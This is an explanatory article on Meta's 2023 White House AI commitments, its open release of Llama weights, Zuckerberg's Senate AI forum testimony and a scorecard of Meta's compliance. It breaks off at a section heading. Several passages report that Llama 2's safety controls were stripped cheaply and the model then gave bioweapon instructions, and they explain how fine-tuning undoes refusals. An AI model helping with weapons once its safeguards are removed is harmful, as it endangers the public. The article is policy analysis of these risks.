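# Meta, the 2023 White House AI commitments and the Senate AI Insight Forums

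## What Meta promised the White House in July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and six other American technology companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety, security and public trustworthiness of their artificial intelligence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments. Meta gave away some of its most advanced AI models, while most of the other companies kept theirs in-house. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended that practice at a closed Senate forum two months after the promises were made. Meta signed a second White House pledge on AI in September 2026.

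### Model weights, open release and the LLaMA leak

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called model weights. These numbers are set during training and determine what the model produces for any given input. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines or train it further, which changes how it behaves.

Most large developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. According to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, Google and OpenAI argue that this curbs misuse, while critics suspect them of wanting to stifle competition. Meta has often chosen open release, publishing the weights for others to download. It calls this "open source", but the term overstates how open the releases are. Users must accept a licence that forbids certain uses, and *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with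 fine print* (Robison, 2023) described terms meant to exclude competitors. Meta also does not release its training data.

Nobody can take back an open release, as Meta (2024) conceded in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying open models. Asked how a developer might regain control of weights already in circulation, the company replied that it knew of no technical method that could withstand a determined, well-funded actor.

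In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama family of language models, for download to researchers it had approved. Within days, the model's weights were on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Fortune (2023) traced the leak to the message board 4chan.

The leak prompted a letter to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023 from the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked for answers by 15 June. They accepted much of the case for openness, agreeing that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect and that a few firms should not own the whole field. But they wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. As an example, they cited a request for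 a note in which a son begs for money to get out of trouble, the standard opening of a family-emergency scam. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused the request, but LLaMA wrote the note.

The senators then asked Meta nine questions. They wanted to know what risk assessments Meta had done before the release, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done since to track misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered running the model on its own servers for researchers, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data in training.

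Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Meta went further in the direction the senators had worried about by releasing Llama 2 free of charge for commercial use as well as research. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quotes Zuckerberg's reason, that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress". This time Meta had put the model through safety tests, including attacks by outsiders, and published an acceptable use policy. Meta signed the White House commitments three days after the release.

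### The signers and their promises

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, represented Meta at the White House. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Clegg welcomed the process and called the promises "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails". He hoped other governments would copy them, and said that companies developing new models should be transparent about how their systems work and should collaborate with government, academia and civil society. The statement did not mention weights or open release.

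The full text takes up a few pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In it, "red-teaming" means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, and "provenance" means data attached to an image or recording that shows where it came from. The last column of the table shows which promises depend on the scope clause, a limiting sentence near the top of the text.

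| No. | Promise | What the companies undertook | Limited to models "in scope"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-teaming | Test major new releases, partly with independent experts, for weapons risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Yes |
| 2 | Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for safety standards and for news of dangerous capabilities | No |
| 3 | Security of weights | Guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit staff access, watch for insider threats | Yes |
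| 4 | Reports of flaws by outsiders | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses | Yes |
| 5 | Marking AI-made images and audio | Add watermarks or provenance data, and build tools to check for them | Yes |
| 6 | Public reporting | Publish each significant new model's capabilities, limits, safety evaluations and test results | Yes |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy, child protection and AI safety | No |
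| 8 | AI for society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate students and workers | No |

The limit does not apply to parts of two promises in the "yes" rows. Under promise 1, the companies also agreed to pursue general safety research, including on how AI systems reach their decisions. Under promise 5, they agreed to work with standards bodies on ways to distinguish AI-made content from other content.

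Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, observed that the government could do little beyond publicly shaming a company that broke its promises. The promises included outside testing, but O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Nobody set up a way to detect broken promises, and Wang and colleagues count this absence of monitoring as the scheme's main design flaw.

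The promises have no end date, but the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The federal government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues point out, did not undo the promises.

Meta probably didn't expect to change much. In a statement for the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Meta (2023) said it had signed because the promises reflected things it had been building into its products "for years". A White House official had told reporters in July that the promises would in some cases change what the companies did.

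### The scope clause

The scope clause limits promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives examples of models that a new one would have to surpass: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The list includes no Meta model, although Meta had released Llama 2 three days before the commitments.

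Kahn noted that, because of this clause, the pledges did nothing about harm from models already available. A company behind the leaders can also publish a better model every year without being bound by promises 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 until one of its models overtakes the whole industry. The commitments do not define "overall more powerful", and a model can easily be the best at mathematics but not at writing. Image generators are a partial exception, because a new one had only to beat existing image generators, with DALL-E 2 as the named example.

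In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains nearly the same eight promises but a different scope clause. The threshold is now "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so a company's new model is covered if it surpasses the company's own previous best, even if rivals have more advanced models.

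It is not entirely clear whether the new wording also bound Meta. Neither the White House's September announcement nor the text of the September commitments extends the new clause to the seven companies from July. The announcement presented a "second round" of commitments from eight named companies and mentioned the July seven only as the earlier group. However, Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which could suggest that the change applied to every company.

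Meta's own statements are inconsistent about which text applied to it. In its paper for the British summit, Meta said it signed in July and applied promise 3 to "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments". That fits the July clause, since the September clause sets its threshold without referring to a frontier. But when Meta wrote to the US agency about the promises in March 2024, it gave the July date and linked to the September text. The link is weak evidence that Meta accepted the stricter September duty, so Meta probably remained bound by the July wording alone.

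### The two wordings applied to two Llama models

The difference is easiest to see by applying both wordings to Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model with 405 billion weights that Meta released openly in July 2024. Both wordings include "current", which can refer either to the day a company signed or to the day it releases a given model, so there are four possible tests.

| Test | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
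|---|---|---|
| July wording, frontier on signing day | Outside | Inside if it beat GPT-4 and the other models of July 2023 |
| July wording, frontier on release day | Outside | Inside only if it beat every model released by July 2024 |
| September wording, company's best on signing day | Outside, since Llama 2 is itself the bar | Inside |
| September wording, company's best on release day | Inside in principle, since it improved on the first LLaMA | Inside |

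Llama 2 does not meet the July test on any reading. CSET described it as reportedly on a par with ChatGPT, and Meta itself compared it with GPT-3, a model older than GPT-4. Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. Meta had also already released Llama 2 when it signed, so a promise about testing before release came too late to cover it. The "inside" in the last row is therefore hypothetical and assumes that the September wording was in force a few days before the signing.

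Whether the commitments covered Llama 3.1 405B depends on the date used to define the frontier. If the frontier stays fixed at July 2023, the model had to beat systems that were a year old by then, which nearly every serious new model will eventually do. If the frontier moves, it had to beat everything its rivals had published in the meantime. A model that only matched the best of them would not be covered, and Meta could have released it without any obligation to the White House to test it or report on it.

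The list of named models suggests a fixed bar, because a reader in 2023 could check a model against it. But "current" most naturally means current when the question comes up, and the companies meant the promises to last for years, which both suggest a moving bar. A moving bar would have the awkward result of binding only the company about to take the lead at any moment and exempting those close behind. Under the September wording, Llama 3.1 405B is covered whichever date is used.

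### Why Meta could sign and still publish its weights

Promise 3 appears to conflict with Meta's practice of releasing its model weights. Kahn singled it out for that reason and asked Meta how it reconciled the two. A spokesperson repeated the argument that wide access spreads the benefits of AI and lets outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and added that Meta had tested Llama 2 for safety.

Promise 3 covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights. It requires a company to stop thieves and leakers from publishing a model, but the company can still publish the model itself. The White House summary similarly said that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". An open release is intentional, and Kahn expected Meta to argue that it had considered the risks.

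Meta later made this reading explicit, saying it would restrict internal access to the weights of frontier systems "until we have completed our pre-release assessment efforts". Five months earlier, in the version for the British summit, Meta had made the same promise without that end point. Under either version the duty is temporary, and for a model that Meta plans to publish, it means keeping the weights secure until release.

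A second leak like LLaMA's would violate the pledge only if the leaked model were in scope. Kahn thought such a leak would clearly be a violation, but the first LLaMA would not have been in scope, so an exact repeat of the 2023 leak would not have broken the pledge.

The critics' larger point is that none of this reduces the main danger of open release. Kahn argued that once the weights are public, anyone can adjust them to remove the guardrails, and neither Meta nor a regulator can prevent it. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien listed open release among the most notable omissions from the announcement. The companies had not said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights. Ee and O'Brien found this unsurprising because the seven companies disagreed so widely on the question. In July 2024, the administration supported open systems and opposed restricting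 them for the time being, according to PBS NewsHour's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024).

A defender of the 2023 commitments can reply that promises 1 and 6 are relevant to open release. Before publishing a model covered by the commitments, Meta would have to red-team it for help with biological or chemical weapons, among other things, and bring in independent experts. It would also have to report on the evaluations and their results, as far as it could responsibly disclose them. Testing is most valuable before release when the weights can't be recalled afterward, and the senators' main complaint about LLaMA had been that Meta seemed to have skipped this testing.

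The reply is fair, but it applies only to models above the frontier and covers only testing. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies never said how red-team results would affect the decision to release. The preamble refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but the numbered promises contain no threshold and no result that would oblige a company to hold a model back. Meta could have tested a model in scope, found that it gave real help to a weapon-maker, reported this and published the weights anyway without breaking the letter of any of the eight commitments.

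## Zuckerberg at the Senate AI Insight Forum

Zuckerberg defended open release in front of most of the Senate on 13 September 2023, less than two months after Meta signed the White House commitments. He spoke at the first of the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held for senators that autumn. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer thanked Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich for helping to bring everyone together.

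### A meeting without questions

The first forum lasted about six hours. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later listed 31 participants. They included Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Zuckerberg came with Nick Clegg. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin represented the Center for Humane Technology, the advocacy group they co-founded. Harris was already well known for wanting social media regulated.

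The forum was held behind closed doors to encourage a more candid conversation, with less of the grandstanding common at public hearings, according to a Washington Post account reprinted in the Press Herald. Schumer's own defence was that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*).

More than two-thirds of the Senate attended. Schumer moderated the first three hours, during which the senators could only listen. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters. Josh Hawley, who had co-signed the June letter to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak, called the meeting "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and wanted a real hearing in public.

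Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, noted that little is known about the first forum beyond official statements, participants' remarks to the press and leaks, which makes it harder to judge what Zuckerberg said. Everyone present raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should intervene in AI, but that was easy to agree to. The Post found some disagreement over open release, the best-known part of which became public through anonymous sources.

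### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Meta published Zuckerberg's prepared opening remarks. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) named safety and access as two defining issues for AI. On safety, he listed what Meta had done for Llama 2, including red-teaming and a responsible use guide for developers. He did not mention the White House commitments. On access, he argued that access to the best AI would increasingly determine which people, companies and economies get ahead.

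Zuckerberg presented open release as a judgement based on the technology of the time. He said Meta's leaders were "not zealots" and thought closed models were good too. He then gave four reasons why he thought openness was the responsible course for now.

Zuckerberg's first argument was about American leadership. He said that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that it would be better for American companies to set the standard because they could work with the US government to shape their models. This is a reason to prefer an American open model to a foreign one, but it does not show that an American company should publish weights at all unless an open model will become the standard whatever American companies do. The government would also have to influence the model before its release.

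Zuckerberg did not quite make the better version of this argument, which is that if a foreign developer has already published a model as good as Meta's, holding Meta's back protects nobody, because a criminal can download the other one. But that only justifies releasing models no more capable than those already available. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, had told senators in July that very few companies could build such large models. He thought governments could therefore still act, and his immediate suggestion was to stop releasing more of them.

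Zuckerberg's second reason was that Meta could build safeguards into its models. He mentioned choosing the training data, red-teaming, fine-tuning and working with cloud providers who add filters. These differ a good deal in how well they hold up once users have the weights:

- A cloud provider's filter sits outside the model, so it does nothing about a person who runs a private copy.
- Fine-tuning, in this context, is extra training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Users who have the weights can undo it with more training.
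- Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because a user can't recover knowledge that the model never had by removing its refusals. A user who already has the material could still train the model on it.
- Red-teaming protects people only if the developer fixes what the testers find or decides against release.

Bengio's testimony is relevant to the second of these. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing a week after Llama 2 came out, published as *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he warned that anyone could take a published model and tune it to a new task very cheaply, compared with the hundred million dollars it cost to train one. His example was a model tuned to behave like an internet troll. He was not reporting a test of Llama 2's safeguards, but access to the weights makes it possible to remove safeguards as well as to tune a model for a new task.

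Zuckerberg partly conceded the point when he said that the filters would cover the systems "most people will actually use". For everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, the systems most people use matter most. But a biological attack would need only a few people, and they would have good reason to avoid the filtered version.

His third reason was outside scrutiny, Meta's usual argument, which he based on the experience of open-source software. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, defended the same idea after a later forum, telling Miller that openness "actually adds transparency" and that tying future security risks to open source was a red herring.

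The comparison with software applies to part of the process. Outsiders with the weights can run tests that a company would not think of or would not allow on its own servers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged at the July hearing that it was hard to detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely, and added that wide deployment creates the risk.

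Outside scrutiny of an open model can make later models and well-run services safer, but it does not fix the copies already in circulation. Meta can use what outsiders find to improve the next Llama, and honest businesses can switch to it. When someone finds a hole in a web browser, most users install the developer's patch because they are the ones in danger. When a language model can help an attacker, the attacker will keep the old copy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had proposed in July that systems which help terrorists build biological weapons "must be recalled from the market", but nobody could carry out such a recall for an open release.

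The fourth reason, wider access, is probably the strongest. A company that has the weights can adapt a model to its own work without depending on a supplier's prices or rules. Even Hawley, a critic of Meta, had said in July that the true nightmare was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations. But people can get much of the benefit by paying for a model on someone else's servers, and Llama 2's licence kept out some competitors. Releasing the weights also gives access to everyone, and Harris objected in a statement to the Post that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

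Zuckerberg ended by saying that if AI systems came close to superintelligence, the balance would shift and Meta would "reconsider this approach". He did not define superintelligence or say who would decide that a model was close to it, and he said only that Meta would reconsider, not that it would stop. The condition also seems to set the wrong threshold. A model could be far from superintelligent and still give serious help with a weapon, and Meta could publish that model without breaking the condition. Altman came closer to a usable rule that day when he told reporters that some open models were fine, that some future ones might not be, and that developers needed to evaluate them as they went.

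### The exchange with Harris

Harris raised the objection about safeguards directly with Zuckerberg. According to the Post, he told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that the same information was already available online. The Post got this from two people with knowledge of the private meeting, whom it did not name.

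Insider published a fuller version about a week later, based on one person familiar with the forum and two senators who were there. In this account, the weapon was anthrax, and Zuckerberg said a guide could be found on YouTube. Harris answered that such guides do not come up on YouTube, and that even if they did, Llama 2 gave more detail and guidance than they could.

The two accounts agree on the main points but differ on how Harris's team got the answer. The Post said the team removed the safeguards. Insider said engineers took the model for a "test drive" and got the answer after some prompting, and it did not mention any alteration. If prompting was enough, Meta's safeguards were weak to begin with, and a closed model could have had the same fault. The demonstration showed a risk specific to open release only if the team had to alter the model. The Post's version is more specific and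 fits better with what Harris was trying to show.

Meta declined to comment to either outlet. Harris and Raskin discussed the day in the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), a podcast episode released five days after the meeting. According to its summary, the episode covers "what it felt like to critique Meta's LLM in front of Mark Zuckerberg". This confirms from Harris's side that the confrontation took place, but the summary does not describe the test.

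A version more flattering to Zuckerberg circulated in 2024. In Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, he finds the same information with a simple Google search and the attendees burst out laughing. The article, published months after the event, repeats a Politico story that relied on an anonymous official's memory. It quotes the official as saying that the demonstration "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga disclosed that it had produced the article partly with a tool called Benzinga Neuro.

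Neither of the 2023 accounts includes laughter or a search carried out in the room. One of the senators who spoke to Insider remembered the exchange as one of the only moments that made people sit up. People can laugh at a sharp reply and still be alarmed, so the stories don't strictly contradict each other. But an audience's reaction isn't enough to support the claim that Zuckerberg "debunked" Harris. Insider's sources agreed that nobody pursued the matter, and the senator recalled that the meeting moved on to the next speaker.

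### Was the answer accurate, and did it help?

Harris and Zuckerberg were arguing about both whether Llama 2's instructions were accurate and whether they gave uplift, meaning help beyond what a would-be attacker could get without the model. An accurate answer can give almost no uplift if it repeats what is in a library book. An answer can also look alarming to a layman but be wrong at a step that only a specialist would notice.

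There is very little evidence about whether the answer was accurate. Neither press account mentions a biologist who checked it, and publishing it for others to check would have been reckless. Two people familiar with Meta told Insider that they would expect detailed instructions of this kind from any language model above a certain size unless its developer restricted it. This makes it easier to believe that Llama 2 produced the answer, but doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked.

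Zuckerberg's reply was about uplift, and a web search is a poor test of that too. A search can show that some information on a subject is public, but not that an untrained person would find the right pages, recognise the mistakes in them and fill the gaps. A proper test would give the same task to two groups of similar people, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model. Experts would mark the results without knowing who had used what, and the difference between the groups would be the uplift. Harris's demonstration had no comparison group, and Zuckerberg only asserted his claim.

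The best public evidence from the time is Amodei's sworn testimony of 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying how AI might contribute to the misuse of biology. Amodei said that some steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that this helped protect the public. The AI tools of the day could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from there, he saw a substantial risk that systems expected in two to three years would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

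Amodei was not a neutral witness, because Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. His opening statement also gave conclusions without numbers. Still, he was admitting that his own industry's products were starting to become dangerous, which someone selling them has no obvious reason to say.

His testimony weakens both men's arguments. If the critical steps are not on Google, Zuckerberg was wrong to suggest that everything an attacker needs is online. But if the tools of July 2023 could supply those steps only unreliably, Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, is unlikely to have supplied them well. Its answer either kept to material already public or went beyond it and probably contained errors. In both cases the uplift was likely small.

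The added risk from Llama 2 may not have been zero. Not all would-be terrorists are competent, and a model that gathers scattered information in one place and answers follow-up questions could help one who is careless or poorly educated. Harris seems to have had this in mind when he talked about the level of guidance. But based on the evidence from 2023, Zuckerberg was probably right that Llama 2 added little.

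The reply is a much weaker defense of stronger open models, because it depends on the model adding little to what is already public. Developers would have to check that this holds for each new model before release. The testers would also need to examine a version with the safeguards removed, because the concern is about someone willing to spend $800 to remove them.

Zuckerberg's reported answer did not address this part of Harris's argument. His reply that the information is online anyway implies that it does not matter whether the safeguards are removed. That position is tolerable for a model with nothing dangerous to add. But for a model of the kind Amodei expected, the safeguards would be most of what kept an attacker from getting the missing steps, and Zuckerberg had offered built-in safeguards as one of his four reasons for open release.

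### The later forums and the Senate roadmap

The remaining eight forums ran from 24 October to 6 December 2023. The Working Group's lists include only one other Meta participant, Neil Potts, a policy executive who attended the fifth forum, on elections and democracy, on 8 November. Meta sent nobody to the second or sixth forums, where participants discussed open models. It also sent nobody to the eighth, on AI risks, where Bengio and Russell spoke and biological weapons came up.

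Others also defended the company's view. Surman attended the sixth forum and was surprised by how little hostility to open models he met. A week earlier, Mozilla had published a joint statement arguing that it was "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to treat proprietary control as the only protection against large-scale harm. More than 1,700 people signed it, including Meta employees and several forum participants.

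In *Statement of Neil Potts* (2023), Potts dealt mainly with how Meta polices election material on Facebook and Instagram. He announced that political advertisers would have to disclose realistic images, video or audio that they had digitally created or altered to mislead, for instance by showing a real person saying something he never said. He also admitted that Meta could not automatically detect whether AI had made realistic content, particularly content from sophisticated actors.

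Potts wrote one sentence about open release, saying that by releasing some of its models, Meta was helping developers build tools that detect misinformation. He did not discuss that others could use the same models to produce misinformation. He described the White House promises as commitments "for frontier AI models", which, like Meta's paper for the British summit, points to the July scope clause.

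The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap for Senate committees. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, reported that the roadmap was poorly received, although IBM's chief executive was among those who praised it. The senators backed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. They took no definite position on open release, but encouraged the relevant committees to "investigate the policy implications of different product release choices", including the differences between closed models, fully open models and those in between.

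Other recommendations indirectly addressed the same problem. The senators urged companies not to release systems that fail to meet industry standards, and they wanted committees to work out when the law should require testing before deployment. They also asked for a way to determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Such a rule would prevent the open release of any model it covered, though the senators did not make that connection in the roadmap.

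## What Meta did about each of the eight promises

The fullest check on whether Meta kept its promises came in August 2025, when Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Meta scored 20 points out of 30, or 66.7%, level with Amazon and above the overall average of 53.3%, but behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It was also slightly below the 69% average for the seven companies that signed in July 2023.

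### How the scoring worked

The commitments don't specify what a company must do to keep them, so the researchers split the text into 30 short pieces and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company uses outside experts for red-teaming. A company got the point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship, whether or not the scope clause covered it.

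Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies earned about half of the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect, and a gap of one or two points between companies means little. The researchers attributed much of their disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

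| Promise | Meta's points | Average of all 16 companies | What Meta missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 2 of 3 (67%) | 35% | Covering every risk on the list |
| 2. Information sharing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 53% | Sharing with government |
| 3. Security of weights | 0 of 3 (0%) | 17% or 23% | All three points |
| 4. Reports of flaws by outsiders | 1 of 2 (50%) | 34% | New bounties, contests or prizes |
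| 5. Marking AI-made images and audio | 4 of 4 (100%) | 92% | Nothing |
| 6. Public reporting | 5 of 7 (71%) | 64% | Societal risks, results of adversarial tests |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 (67%) | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

Meta scored above the average on every promise except securing model weights. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that Meta did nothing. Only promise 6 required the companies to publish anything, so some of Meta's ten zeros are much stronger evidence against it than others.

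### Red-teaming and information sharing

Meta got points for internal and external red-teaming. Its internal teams covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It also hired outside experts and took part in the public Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

Meta did not get the third point, which was for breadth of testing. Promise 1 lists the risks that a company's testing must cover, and the researchers found no evidence that Meta tested whether its models could copy themselves or what happened when they used tools and interacted with other systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got this point.

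A Meta spokesperson confirmed to the newsletter Transformer, for its 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the company did not specifically test for self-replication. Meta did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could count as a precursor. That test has some value, because a model that can't break into computers would be less able to spread to them. But promise 1 lists self-replication and cyber capabilities separately, so testing for one does not fulfill the promise to test for the other.

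Tool use has become more important since then. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (July 2026) describes a model built for agentic tasks, in which an AI system carries out many steps on its own, and reports major gains in using tools and computers. Two months later, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which also holds the user's data.

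*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the agent's design so that users can judge how far to trust it. Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the Muse models. In October, Meta also outlined safeguards for agents that use its newer Muse Wonder models to act on a user's behalf (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). A virtual machine limits what a misbehaving agent can reach, but a company also needs to find out before release how the agent might misbehave, which is the subject of Promise 1.

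Meta's three points for information sharing all came from belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practice, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which was set up by a government agency and included all 16 companies. The score was based on membership rather than on anything Meta had shared. Joining a forum is part of what promise 2 requires, so the credit is fair, but that part is easy to meet. Meta was also late to join the Frontier Model Forum, becoming a member in May 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded it in July 2023, the month of the signing.

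The point Meta missed was for sharing information with government. OpenAI and Anthropic earned it through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Meta said it had met promise 2 by publishing material on what its models could and couldn't do. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they counted only information that wasn't already public.

Meta's position has some basis, because a government can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission. But it can only do so after the release, when it is too late to ask the company to fix a dangerous capability first.

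### Security of weights and reports of flaws

Meta scored zero on promise 3 in both the paper's text and its table of scores. It did not describe any security practices specific to Llama's weights. It said it intended to watch for insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started, and it offered no proof that it limited staff access. Most other companies did no better. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table.

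This is probably the weakest evidence against Meta. A company has good reason to keep thieves from learning how it protects its most valuable files. The researchers accepted this, but pointed out that for each of the three questions, at least one company had published something adequate. Meta could presumably have confirmed that it had an insider-threat programme without describing how it worked.

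The missing evidence matters most for a model whose weights Meta has not published. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta claimed Muse Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude but had not said whether it would publish the weights. Until Meta publishes them, a thief could gain access to weights that nobody can download, and a statement of intent from 2023 offers little reassurance.

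Meta's missing point on promise 4 looks like a scoring mistake. Companies can meet the promise either by setting up new bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws, or by adding their AI systems to an existing bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security problems. Meta did the second, including its large language models in its bounty for privacy and security flaws. The researchers scored the two options as separate questions, so Meta lost a point for not doing something optional. If they had combined the two questions, Meta and Amazon would each have 20 points out of 29, or 69%.

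According to Transformer, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and cases where someone got a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that even a bounty with these gaps arguably complied with the promise.

He is right about the wording, but the exclusions are hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Meta's bounty did not pay outsiders for finding ways around the safeguards, the kind of weakness Harris had raised at the Senate forum.

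### Marking AI content and reporting on models

Fourteen companies got full marks on promise 5, many only because their main models made no images or audio. Meta, by contrast, had introduced AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking AI-generated speech, and put visible labels on realistic images made with its AI. It was also building tools to spot markers that follow shared technical standards, and it helped develop such standards through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group.

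Meta earned the points for having these tools, and they reveal little about how well the tools work. Promise 5 calls for "robust" mechanisms, but anyone can crop a visible label out of a picture. Neil Potts admitted that Meta could not automatically detect realistic AI-made content. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reports that three months later, in February 2024, Meta said it would start labelling images from leading AI tools, using invisible markers that the industry was developing.

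That improved on what Potts had described, but it works only when the maker of an image leaves a marker in it. A person who runs an open image model on his own computer can skip that step. OPB added that methods for labelling audio and video were less developed, even though people had already used fake recordings to mislead voters.

For promise 6, the researchers relied mainly on Meta's model card for Llama 3.3, a document published alongside the model to describe it. The card gave benchmark results, limitations, and intended and prohibited uses. It also covered safety evaluations on cybersecurity, child safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It did not report on societal risks such as fairness and bias, which promise 6 explicitly mentions. It described how Meta had attacked the model in testing but did not disclose the results.

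These two zeros are the hardest for Meta to defend because Promise 6 is a promise to publish. Meta can say it did the work for the other promises without disclosing it, but not publishing for a model in scope breaks this one. The missing test results also matter more for Meta than for a company with closed models, since people outside Meta needed them to judge whether the weights were safe to release. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, made a similar complaint about the whole industry. He told Transformer that even where companies said they had done thorough red-teaming, outsiders knew neither the results nor exactly what the companies had tested for.

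Meta appears to have become less open about its models since then. *They asked for regulation*, a ControlPlane Labs blog post critical of the industry, reports that Meta lost 29 points in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 questions about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year. A stricter index could lower everyone's score, but Meta's fell 12 points more than the average. The index also covers matters outside the White House promises, such as training data and computing power, so the drop doesn't show that Meta's safety reports in particular got worse.

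Meta continued to publish on safety. In April 2026 it launched the first Muse model with *Introducing Muse Spark*, and on the same day it released an article on development and testing, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

### Child protection and the chatbot affair

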